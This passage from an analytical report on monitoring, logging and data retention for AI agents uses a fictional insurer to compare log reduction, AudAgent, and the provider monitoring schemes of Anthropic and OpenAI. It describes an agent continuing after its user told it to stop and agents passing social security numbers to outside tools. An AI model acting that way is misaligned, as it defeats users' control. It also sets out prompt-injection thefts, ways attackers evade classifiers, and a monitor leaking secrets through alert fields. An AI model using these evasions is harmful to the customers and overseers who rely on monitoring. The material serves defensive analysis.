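| 09:14:12 | Medical lookup on a car claim | *f*(1) = 25 | Nothing |
| 09:14:21 | Message to a new outside address | *f*(2) = 20 | Nothing |
| 09:14:21 | The same message, second share | *f*(3) = 29 | The secret |

With all three shares, the analyst computes

*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 75 − 60 + 29 = 44,

which leaves 13 after division by 31, and decrypts the name. With two shares, all 31 possible secrets remain equally likely, because for each of them there is exactly one curve that passes through both points. A real system would use far larger numbers, so that nobody could simply try them all.

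The scheme prevents an analyst from decrypting a handler's name out of curiosity or under pressure from a manager. But the logger still receives every name before encrypting it, so an attacker who controls the logger can read the names.

How many innocent people it exposes depends heavily on how long shares stay valid. Suppose the insurer's 80 handlers each run 40 tasks a day, and one task in 1,000 produces a share by mistake. Over a month of 20 working days, a handler collects 0.8 false shares on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of collecting three or more is

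1 − *e*^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2) ≈ 4.7%,

so the log would wrongly reveal about four of the 80 handlers every month. If the logger starts a new curve for each handler every day, the same errors reveal about one handler in five years. The price is that the log never reveals a thief who earns only two shares a day, however long the thefts continue.

Prompt injection causes a more basic problem. In the insurer's incident, the three shares correctly reveal the account that ran the task, but its owner is innocent. An outsider could deliberately expose a handler by sending poisoned emails until there are enough shares to reveal the handler's name. The rules also have to exist beforehand, so a new type of attack may produce no shares. Threshold identification suits thefts by insiders better than attacks through an agent. When an attack comes through an agent, the insurer should first investigate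 the source of the instruction and treat the handler's name as a lead.

### What detection loses

Every reduction of a log removes some relationship between events, and any detector that relied on that relationship stops working. For the insurer, the main losses would be these:

| Reduction | Still detectable | No longer detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all content | Attachment sent to a new address after a medical lookup | A planted instruction; a false answer to a known customer |
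| Replace outside addresses with unrelated codes | Many messages to one address | An address that imitates a partner's |
| Change handlers' codes daily | A theft that takes minutes | Four unexplained files a day for a week |
| Round times to the hour | An unusual number of lookups | The nine seconds between lookup and sending |
| Keep only hourly totals | A flood of outgoing messages | One theft among 38 outgoing messages |

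Removing content from the logs weakens detection most for attacks that leave the agent's usual steps unchanged. If a planted instruction makes the agent give a customer the wrong bank details, the logged tools, sizes and times may all look normal. Some other losses can be avoided if software computes a field such as "resembles a known address: yes" before it replaces the address with a code.

Network security staff faced the same trade-off when they began to share records of internet traffic. If each network address is replaced with an unrelated code, an analyst can no longer see that an attacker is trying neighbouring addresses one after another. A coding method can give neighbouring addresses related codes, but then a person who learns one real address can work out roughly what the others are.

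Outsiders can also plant a marker in a log to recognise later. For example, someone could send the insurer an email of an unusual size and note the time. If they later obtain the pseudonymous log, they can find the record by its size and time and read the code of the handler who dealt with the email. With 412 tasks an hour, rounding times to the minute leaves about seven candidate records, and the exact size would usually identify the right one. Rounding sizes too makes this harder, but it also hides small differences that a detector might use.

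Khan and Kumar K S built a prototype that reduced the transcripts of the 45 coding sessions to a ledger of the agents' work without content. The ledger took up 20% of the space of the transcripts and contained no matches for credentials.

Their analysis also shows which metadata are worth keeping. They traced 24 pairs of sessions in which the later session reused a file from the earlier one. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of these pairs, because the median gap was 8.8 days. Following the files found all 24. This requires the log to keep only a stable code for each file, not its text. However, if the insurer changed its file codes every day, it would lose most of these links. Changing session codes daily would also have split the 19 of 45 sessions that lasted more than 24 hours.

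The outcome of each action is another useful field that is easy to record. Of 3,548 changes to files that the coding agent requested, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded only the requests would make those 40 look completed. In a theft investigation, such an error could mean telling patients that a thief has their files when the transfer failed.

Khan and Kumar K S studied whether agents had finished and checked their work, so their results do not show how many attacks a monitor would miss without access to content. A log's size is also not evidence of how well attacks can be detected from it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

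The insurer can measure on its own system how much security it loses by reducing the records. It would plant attacks in copies of ordinary tasks, run one monitor on the full records and another on the reduced ones, and adjust both until they raise the same number of false alarms. The difference in missed attacks is the loss. The test needs a fair number of attacks, because even if the monitor with reduced records catches all of 100, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. A monitor that misses 3% of attacks has a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching 100 in a row. Some of the planted attacks should change only the content of an answer, or the test will understate the loss.

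### Checking an agent against a written policy

A company that has separated its purposes still has to check that people and programs respect the separation. AudAgent, a policy checker that runs on the user's own device, automates part of this check for programs.

AudAgent first has several language models read the privacy policy and list its rules. The models then vote on each item. If each of *M* models judges correctly with probability *α*, and *m* of them vote for an item, then the probability that the item really belongs to the policy is

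1 / (1 + ((1 − *α*)/*α*)^(2*m* − *M*)).

If four models are each right 80% of the time and three of them vote for the same answer, the formula gives a 94% probability that the answer is correct. It assumes that the models make independent errors. Zheng and colleagues call this assumption idealised because models may share training data, so the real figure is probably lower.

While the agent runs, the detector Presidio looks for personal data in its messages and tool calls, and AudAgent checks whatever Presidio finds against the list. Zheng and colleagues used AudAgent and found that many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to pass US social security numbers to outside tools. AudAgent can block such a transfer even if the policy does not mention it.

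AudAgent is much better at checking who receives data than at checking why they receive it. Policies often state purposes as vaguely as "to improve our services", so AudAgent records only whether a piece of data was relevant, meaning that the data appeared again later in the task. The stolen medical files were relevant by this test because the agent read them and then attached them to a message.

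AudAgent's measure of retention has a similar weakness. If an email address appears at the start of a task and again three seconds later, AudAgent records a retention period of three seconds. The mail service may keep the address for years, but AudAgent runs on the user's device and can't detect that. AudAgent also records the recipient as the tool that received the data, for example Gmail. If a policy lets the agent send medical files through the mail service, a check based only on the tool would accept record 8, no matter who the files were sent to.

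### Why a query log can't prove a purpose

The usual check on human readers is a log of their queries, but this log doesn't show how they use the results. Suppose two analysts at the insurer each request the times of all tasks that one handler ran in March. One looks for signs of a stolen account, while the other passes the times to the handler's manager. Their entries in the query log are identical, including the stated purpose.

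A query log can still help an auditor show that an analyst's stated purpose was false, though it can rarely confirm that the purpose was true. If the analyst claims to be investigating an alarm, the auditor can compare the queries with what a reasonable investigation of that alarm would need. An alarm about one outgoing message, for example, wouldn't justify requesting the task times of all 80 handlers. A query that fits the stated purpose is much weaker evidence of honesty, since a careful cheat will only make queries that an honest analyst might have made.

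It can do even this only if readers can't edit it. Khan and Kumar K S protect their ledger with a chain of hashes, in which each entry *e*ᵢ gets the value

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

In a log chained with SHA-256, a standard hash function, changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. One prototype can check about 126,000 entries a second. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from the altered entry onwards, so the insurer should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the security team.

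To detect misuse after someone has read the log, a company needs evidence from wherever the data end up. Agrawal and colleagues suggest planting invented records, which they call fingerprints. The insurer could add fictitious customers with working email addresses to its log. Any message to one of these addresses would show that somebody had taken data from the log. If a thief copies a random 1% of the records, the chance of taking at least one of *n* fingerprints is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% with 100 fingerprints and 95% with 300. A thief who wants only injury claims will miss fingerprints that describe car damage, so the fingerprints need to cover the kinds of records a thief would value most.

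Fingerprints work when stolen data produce a visible event such as an email. They would not reveal a manager who quietly uses task times to decide bonuses. To detect that, the insurer would have to look at the bonuses and ask the manager what evidence they were based on.

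## Monitoring by model providers without staff reading the logs

A program that looks for planted instructions has to read the insurer's mail, even if no employee does. Model providers have the same problem on a much larger scale. They want to detect when someone uses their models to prepare an attack, but the prompts that would reveal this arrive alongside prompts from banks, hospitals and law firms, which do not want outsiders reading their work.

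In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether a provider has to keep customers' prompts for monitoring. By November, both offered a system in which software, but not the provider's staff, reads stored prompts. The two systems still differ in who is told about an alarm, and customers can check only part of what either company promises.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

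*Zero data retention* (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's staff also cannot review the content under ZDR. Software still checks each request for misuse during processing.

The name is stronger than the terms, which have several exceptions:

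- *Suspected child abuse images.* US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them and keeps any suspect image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.
- *Law and misuse.* Anthropic may store content under its ZDR agreements where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.
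- *Features and outside tools.* Some functions of OpenAI's API store data even with ZDR switched on. An outside tool that receives data follows its own operator's rules.
- *The customer's own logs.* An answer on a Microsoft support forum points out that ZDR does not affect a customer's application logs or traces.

The last exception matters most to the insurer because ZDR would remove the provider's copy of the three patients' medical files but leave all ten records in the insurer's own log.

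### From the 30-day rule to customer storage

Anthropic ended ZDR for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models or later ones of similar capability. This affected organisations that had ZDR but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

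By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If software flags one as potentially harmful, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Eligible customers can also have Anthropic encrypt certain data with a key held in the customer's own key service, which logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The customer can monitor this access and cut it off, but until then Anthropic's systems can still read the data, because they need the key to process it.

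The strongest complaints came from users of Amazon Bedrock, through which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) use models from several companies. Bedrock had previously kept prompts away from the models' makers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers could use the new models only with a setting that sent prompts and outputs outside AWS to Anthropic, where people might review them. The security researcher Chris Farris argued that this destroyed Bedrock's main advantage. A regulated company would have to list Anthropic as a sub-processor (a firm that handles personal data on behalf of another processor) and revisit its contracts and legal basis. Security teams received no advance notice. Customers could block the sharing across a whole organisation, but only a subsection of the documentation mentioned this.

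Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule, according to a Verge report quoted by TokenKarma. On 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models because of a US export control directive, which was unrelated to the rule. AWS later offered Fable again on different terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores the data and does any human review, and it shares nothing with the models' makers. This resolves Farris's complaint about the AWS boundary, but the 30-day period still applies.

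On 19 August, OpenAI previewed *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced an alternative, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), together with Fable 5.1. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the change as a retreat after pressure from business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* attributes it to work with more than 100 of those customers. Anthropic is giving eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until EFS is ready for them.

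Anthropic began rolling out Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. Customers now keep the prompts and responses on their own servers for 30 days (Europa Press, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos*, 2026). Interim zero data retention (ZDR) on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026.

### Why detection over time needs a memory

The case for retention has four steps:

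1. Some serious misuse becomes visible only when someone compares several requests, sessions or accounts.
2. Software that judges each request alone and then discards it cannot make this comparison.
3. A provider that wants to catch such misuse therefore has to keep something from earlier requests.
4. What it should keep is the full text, for 30 days, in its own systems.

There is good reason to accept the first step, that some misuse is visible only when requests are compared over time. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A thief who has stolen a company's access credentials may send requests that each look ordinary and stand out only against the company's usual traffic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against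 roughly 50 organisations in which an agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI adds a case with no attacker, in which an agent carries on after its user has told it to stop. These examples show that the problem exists, but neither company reports in its announcement how many attacks could have been caught only by comparing requests over time.

The second and third steps are nearly true by definition. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect anything over time if it keeps no memory over time. Anthropic already kept a little information under ZDR, namely its classifiers' results.

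The fourth step is much weaker, because a provider could store a count of flagged requests for each account instead of the prompts. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of the requests in an attack whose author has split the work into harmless-looking parts. One flag is weak evidence, but over 300 requests an ordinary account collects three flags on average and the attacker's account collects nine. If the flags are independent and the provider investigates every account with at least eight, it catches the attacker about 68% of the time and wrongly investigates about 1.2% of ordinary accounts.

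Counts fail if the attacker uses ten accounts with 30 requests each. Each account then collects 0.9 flags on average, against 0.3 for an ordinary one, and no threshold separates them well. The text of the prompts might reveal that all ten accounts used the same unusual wording. Counts also cover only what the classifier was built to detect when it ran, so a provider that learns of a new technique has to search last month's prompts for it rather than last month's scores. And if the provider has 10,000 ordinary accounts, the threshold in the example produces about 120 false alarms, and somebody has to look at what those users wrote to sort them out.

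There are real security reasons to keep text as well as scores, but they do not show that the provider has to hold the text or that its staff have to read it. In August, Gogia described the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI as being about how much original content to keep beyond the signals. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. The 30-day storage period also has little published support. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without showing why it should be 30 days.

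### OpenAI's variants

OpenAI's API documentation describes six monitoring arrangements, including the two forms of PSP. All six are subject to the exception for suspected child abuse images.

| Arrangement | Content kept for monitoring | Human review by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days | Not excluded |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, apart from rare cases involving images and files | No, apart from those cases |
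| ZDR | As above; the API also ignores requests to store responses | As above |
| ZDR with PSP | Prompts and responses, in storage that the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

Modified Abuse Monitoring suits a customer that objects to the monitoring logs but wants features that store responses, such as long-running conversations. Under ZDR, the provider stores less data, but the customer loses some of those features.

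A customer may not be able to choose which row applies. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for particular customers, after written notice, and to apply Private Retention instead. It can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Safety Retention resembles Anthropic's June rule in that staff may read flagged content, but Anthropic stored everything for 30 days, while OpenAI stores only what its classifiers flag. The two companies' terms were therefore closer than the public contrast in August suggested. OpenAI treated retention as an exception to ZDR, whereas Anthropic had made retention a condition of using the model.

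The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that PSP does not change the settings of consumer ChatGPT plans, which ZDR never covered.

### How a prompt moves through each system

Suppose a thief steals the insurer's credentials for its model provider and uses them over several days to work on break-ins elsewhere. The table shows what happens to the thief's prompts in both systems, assuming the insurer has switched on all of Anthropic's options.

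| Step | OpenAI: ZDR with PSP | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|
| First check | Software checks each exchange alone | Software checks each request alone |
| Storage | Encrypted storage that the insurer controls | The insurer's own cloud account |
| Keys | The insurer controls access | The insurer holds the keys |
| Later automated check | Software looks for patterns across related exchanges | Software looks for patterns in a rolling window of traffic |
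| Signal | A full alert for the insurer; a category and severity for OpenAI | A "Safety Case" for the insurer, without prompts or responses |
| Review | The insurer investigates; OpenAI decides whether to act on the account | The insurer's staff investigate; Anthropic's staff need not |

Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data have reached the customer's storage. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay within its environment. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter a database. A customer can collect Safety Cases from its storage or through an API and feed them into its ordinary security tools.

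Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as three separate options. An insurer that turns on only the first two may still be subject to human review.

The most important difference between the systems is who receives the signal. In this example the insurer is a victim, and an alert sent straight to its security team is ideal because the team can cancel the stolen credentials within minutes. If the insurer's own managers were planning the break-ins, the same alert would warn the culprits. OpenAI can respond to such a customer because it receives its own signal, although it would have to decide whether to suspend a paying company based only on a category and a severity. Anthropic describes sending flags directly to customers but does not explain in its announcement what its own enforcement staff learn. Limiting EFS to eligible organisations reduces the risk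 that the customer is malicious, since a bank is less likely than an anonymous account to be a front for criminals.

If customers store the records, a dishonest customer might also delete or alter them before the monitoring software reads them. A provider could guard against this by keeping a keyed hash of each exchange as it processes it. The software would then recompute the hashes from the customer's copy and compare them with the provider's, which would reveal missing or changed exchanges without the provider storing any text.

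An attack spread over several companies is harder to detect. If a thief uses stolen credentials at five insurers, each insurer's storage holds only part of the pattern. Both providers stress detection across accounts, but it is unclear from their announcements whether the software compares accounts that belong to different customers. It could do so by collecting short signals from each customer's storage in one place. The provider would then hold its own records again, though they would reveal much less than the logged text.

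The original theft from the insurer might not trigger an alert in either system, because it took 19 seconds in a single task and the mail tool had permission to send the files. Even if it did, a Safety Case would not quote the customer's email, so the insurer would still need record 3 in its own log.

### The critics' case and the companies' replies

The Stack points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. This may change little for a company that already logs its agents' content. But a law firm that relied on ZDR and kept no prompts now has to build up a 30-day archive of its most confidential work to use the best models. EFS also replaces a single target for attackers, the provider's store of secrets from thousands of companies, with thousands of smaller ones, some of which will be less well protected than Anthropic's.

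The companies reply that customers asked for this. Firms in regulated industries told Anthropic that if another outside party held their data, they would have to notify their own clients and change contracts, and that they already had approved cloud storage. A security executive at the bank Wells Fargo welcomed an arrangement that keeps the logs under the bank's own keys. This reasoning is good for Wells Fargo but less relevant to a dental practice with no security team. Help Net Security describes the design feedback as coming from a self-selected group of large buyers.

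Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Moving the data to a customer's account at AWS or Google does not remove this concern, because those companies are American too. Encrypting the data with keys that the cloud company cannot use on its own would help more than moving it.

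**Customers can't verify the promises.** Gogia considers the designs entirely workable, since security tools have relied on derived signals for a generation, but thinks the difficulty is verification. A customer can see in its own storage's audit log that the monitor decrypted 4,000 prompts on Tuesday, but like a log of analysts' queries, this log doesn't show what happened to the prompts afterwards.

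The companies offer contractual promises, keys that customers can withdraw, and design documentation. These give customers grounds for a lawsuit and a way to stop the processing, both of which have some deterrent value. However, none of these measures is evidence that the software does only what its maker describes.

**The review work moves to customers.** Help Net Security tells security managers at regulated firms that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. Gogia similarly argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation but doesn't remove it. How much work this is depends on the rate of false alarms, which the announcements do not give. The insurer's 80 handlers run about 3,200 tasks a day. If one task in 1,000 raises a false alarm, the insurer has about three a day to clear, and its staff may have to open medical files each time. At one in 100, it would need a small team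 to clear them.

Anthropic argues that customers' own reviewers are the right people to do the review. Many of its customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, inside information or drug-safety reports, and their reviewers already have the training and clearance. The argument is persuasive on confidentiality. But a customer's reviewer has seen only one company's traffic, and so is likely to be worse than a provider's specialist at recognising a new kind of attack. OpenAI lets customers voluntarily share content with it for an appeal or an investigation, which helps if the customer knows enough to ask.

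EFS itself is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing, reading, writing and moving the data.

### Confidential computing as a possible proof

*Confidential computing* could supply some of the missing evidence. It uses processors with a protected area whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the administrator of the machine cannot read it. With *remote attestation*, the processor also proves to a distant customer which program is running inside. For the insurer, the exchange would go roughly like this:

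1. An auditor whom the insurer trusts examines the monitoring program and computes its hash, *h*.
2. The provider loads the program into the protected area. The program creates a pair of keys there, and the private key never leaves.
3. The insurer sends a fresh random number, *n*. The processor signs a statement that contains *h*, *n* and the program's public key.
4. The insurer's key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If *h* matches the audited program and *n* is the number it sent, the service encrypts the storage key with the program's public key.

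Only the audited program can now decrypt the insurer's prompts. If the provider changes even one line of the program's code, *h* changes and the key service does not release the key. The random number stops the provider from replaying an old statement.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless, so someone still has to read the code and limit what it can send out. This limit is easy to calculate if alerts contain only a few fixed fields. An alert with 16 possible categories and four levels of severity can take 64 values, so it carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A password of 20 random characters, drawn from the 94 printable ones, contains about 131 bits, so a malicious program would need 22 alerts to leak it through these fields. A cap of five alerts a day and a fixed delivery time would slow the leak further. Adding a free-text description of each incident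 would remove this protection, because one paragraph can hold many passwords.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali presents this approach as stronger and easier to audit than policy alone. Tetali leads the team at OpenAI that builds such infrastructure, and still calls it an open area of exploration. The problems Tetali lists include trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are especially difficult for a misuse detector because its makers need to change it whenever attackers change their methods, and each change produces a new hash that customers have to approve. The makers also want to keep the detector's rules secret from attackers, so they can't publish the code for everyone to inspect. An independent auditor could approve each version in confidence, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

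The insurer would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. Confidential computing would still be much better than a promise, because to cheat, a provider would have to defeat the hardware or deceive the auditor.

### Clio and the aggregate alternative

A provider can also let its staff study groups of conversations without opening individual ones. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary that should omit private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see a map of topics with the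 number of conversations in each.

Grouping similar conversations is useful for finding misuse that nobody thought to look for. Clio helped Anthropic uncover a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce search engine spam, although the individual conversations did not stand out. A classifier needs someone to define the misuse beforehand, whereas an analyst can notice an unusual group without any definition.

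Clio's software has to read stored conversations before it can group them, so the questions about storage and keys remain. The minimum group size that protects private individuals also hides a lone attacker. If a group needs conversations from at least 50 accounts (an invented figure), a thief's conversations from ten accounts are too few to form their own group and end up in a larger one about network administration.

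Acting on a finding also means identifying the accounts in the group, which ends the protection that aggregation provides. Someone needs authority to do this and perhaps to read what the account owners wrote. The group descriptions can also expose private information. They start in class 4 because they are free text derived from content, and Anthropic checks them with a language model that can miss a revealing detail. A description such as "claims handlers summarising injury reports" would be harmless if it covered 300 insurers, but if it covered only one, it would reveal what that company does with its customers' files.

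## How long to keep each class

Anthropic has not shown why its customers should keep prompts for 30 days rather than 10 or 100. The insurer must also decide how long to keep its own log. If it deletes customers' emails after a week and learns of the theft after a month, nobody can find the planted instruction or show that the handler was not at fault. Keeping the emails for ten years would let a thief who breaks into the log take ten years of them.

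### A model of the trade-off

Investigations usually start some time after the event. Let *F*(*T*) be the share that start within *T* years. If the insurer keeps each record for *T* years, investigators have the record they need in that share of cases. If there are *μ* incidents a year, and having the record for an incident brings a gain of *v*, the log is worth *μvF*(*T*) a year.

The cost comes from breaches of the log itself. If the insurer writes *λ* records a year, the log holds *λT* of them at any time. If a thief copies it with probability *h* in a given year, and each stolen record does harm *c*, the expected harm is *hλcT* a year. The net benefit is

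*N*(*T*) = *μvF*(*T*) − *hλcT*.

Keeping records a little longer pays as long as

*μvf*(*T*) > *hλc*,

where *f*(*T*) is the density of the delay, the rate at which *F* grows with *T*. The right-hand side is constant, but the left-hand side eventually falls, because few investigations concern very old events.

The simplest assumption is an exponential delay with mean *τ*, for which *f*(*T*) = (1/*τ*)*e*^(−*T*/*τ*). Setting the two sides equal gives *e*^(−*T*/*τ*) = *τhλc*/(*μv*), so the best period is

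*T* = *τ* ln(*μv*/(*τhλc*)).

If *μv* is smaller than *τhλc*, the logarithm is negative and the insurer should not keep the record at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean delay is 0.15 years (55 days), the insurer has two incidents a year, and each available record is worth $500,000. The chance of a breach is 2% a year, and the log gains a million records a year, counting everything of one class from one task as a single record. This is close to the insurer's volume, since its 80 handlers run about 800,000 tasks in 250 working days. If a stolen content record does $20 of harm, then

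*T* = 0.15 × ln(1,000,000/60,000) ≈ 0.42 years, or 154 days.

If a stolen metadata record does $0.20 of harm, the 60,000 becomes 600 and *T* is 406 days. Reducing the harm a hundredfold makes the period only 2.6 times longer because *T* depends on the logarithm of *c*. Nobody knows *c* precisely, but an insurer that misjudges it by a factor of two gets the period wrong by only 38 days.

The table compares the best period for content with two round numbers.

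| Content kept for | Investigations with the record | Benefit a year | Expected harm a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 42% | $422,000 | $33,000 | $389,000 |
| 154 days | 94% | $940,000 | $169,000 | $771,000 |
| 365 days | 99.9% | $999,000 | $400,000 | $599,000 |

These results depend on what *v* measures. If the insurer already has the metadata, *v* is only the value that the content adds to it. An email that adds $100,000 to an investigation instead of $500,000 is worth keeping for 66 days. A credential adds almost nothing, so its best period is zero. Copies of medical files also add little as long as the originals stay in the medical database, because the log then needs only a reference to each file and its version.

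The harm *c* has to include harm to the people in the log. An insurer that counts only its own fines and lost customers will keep records for too long. The formula also leaves out a legal limit. Under Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, a controller may keep data that identify people for only as long as its purposes require, even if keeping them longer would be profitable.

The model leaves out misuse by the insurer's own staff and treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although a larger store may attract more thieves. Both are reasons to keep less. But the model also counts every stolen record as equally harmful, and the tenth copy of a diagnosis does less harm than the first, which is a reason to keep more.

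### How late attacks come to light

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) has the best recent figures on *dwell time*, the number of days an attacker spends in a system before someone notices. Mandiant is Google's incident response business, and the report is based on more than 500,000 hours of its investigations in 2025. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) adds separate median dwell times for intrusions that victims found themselves and those that outsiders reported.

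| Intrusions investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 |
| Found by the victim | Median 9 days |
| Reported by an outsider | Median 25 days |
| Espionage | Median 122 days |
| North Koreans posing as ordinary IT workers | Median 122 days |
| BRICKSTORM, a hidden back door often installed on network devices | Mean 393 days |

Detection delays have a long tail. Most intrusions are detected quickly, but a few go unnoticed for a year or more. An exponential distribution does not fit these figures, because with a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 280 million would go unnoticed for 393 days.

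A mixture of two exponential delays shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose 90% of incidents have a mean delay of 20 days and 10% have a mean of 393. The overall mean is 57 days, close to the 55 in the first calculation, but the best retention period is very different.

| Assumed delay | Content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 55 days | 154 days | 406 days |
| Mixture, mean 57 days | 79 days | 3.4 years |
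| The same mixture, with records of slow incidents worth ten times as much | 331 days | 5.9 years |

With the mixture, the insurer should delete content sooner and keep metadata longer. Keeping content for a year instead of 79 days would help in another 6% of investigations, which is worth $60,000 a year, but it would add $314,000 of expected harm. Keeping metadata does so little harm that the insurer can hold it long enough for the slow cases.

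The last row reverses the result for content. Slow intrusions are often espionage, and a company that fears espionage may value investigating them far more than investigating ordinary intrusions. The insurer's choice for content therefore depends less on the average delay than on how much it would pay to understand a rare, slow attack.

Mandiant's data comes from clients whose incidents were serious enough to call in specialists, and it omits intrusions that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest delays before detection are probably longer than its figures show. The figures also cover all kinds of intrusions, and attacks through agents may differ. The thief in the insurer's case needed the agent for only 19 seconds, but the insurer might not learn of the theft until a patient finds a diagnosis online months later.

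A missing record can also harm the people it was about. Mandiant warns that a company that cannot determine how far an intrusion went may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. Without record 6, the insurer could not tell which three patients to warn and might have to alarm everyone with a medical file.

Mandiant calls the usual 90 days of retention insufficient. In *M-Trends 2026*, its head of consulting, Kutscher (2026), recommends keeping logs well beyond that. More than half of the espionage cases went unnoticed for over 90 days. That makes the advice sound for the logs Kutscher mentions, which come from network devices and the software that runs virtual machines, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping customers' letters.

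### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service

In May 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 began breaking into email accounts with a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let it forge proof of identity. A US panel of officials and industry experts, the Cyber Safety Review Board, linked the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group accessed the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

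The State Department discovered the intrusion from metadata. It had paid for a premium licence that included a log of each access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written a rule to flag unusual access by applications. The Commerce Department had no such licence. When it asked for the earlier entries, Microsoft could not supply them because it had never collected them, so a longer retention period would not have helped.

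Longer retention might have helped establish when the intrusion began. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, about a month before the State Department raised the alarm. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because that date was based on logs normally kept for 30 days.

How the group got the key remains unknown. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) suggested that the group had taken it from a crash dump in 2021, after breaking into an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence of this because of its retention policies. In March 2024, Microsoft added that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

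The Board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to customers' data for at least six months by default. For signing keys, it recommended keeping records of access for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, and perhaps ten years for some especially valuable logs.

In October 2023, Microsoft began to lengthen its standard default retention period from 90 to 180 days. It also moved the mailbox log into the standard licence. Premium customers kept their default of one year and could extend it to ten. In March 2026, kurtsh (2026), a personal blog, listed the same defaults for US government customers.

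Keeping logs for 180 days would have covered the period when the intrusion may have begun, but not the theft of a key two years before anyone noticed. Keeping every log for years to cover such a theft would be wasteful. Records of who used a key are few and contain no letters, so they cost little to keep. The insurer could apply the Board's rule to the credential for its medical database, recording each use but not the credential itself.

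### Legal and official periods

Several authorities have set or recommended retention periods for logs.

| Rule | Applies to | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | At least six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations that use such systems | At least six months | As above |
| US memorandum M-21-31 (2021) | Federal agencies | Mostly 12 months in active storage and 18 in cold storage; 72 hours for full network traffic | Rescinded in May 2026 |
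| US memorandum M-26-14 (2026) | Federal agencies | Six months searchable, one year retrievable | In force |
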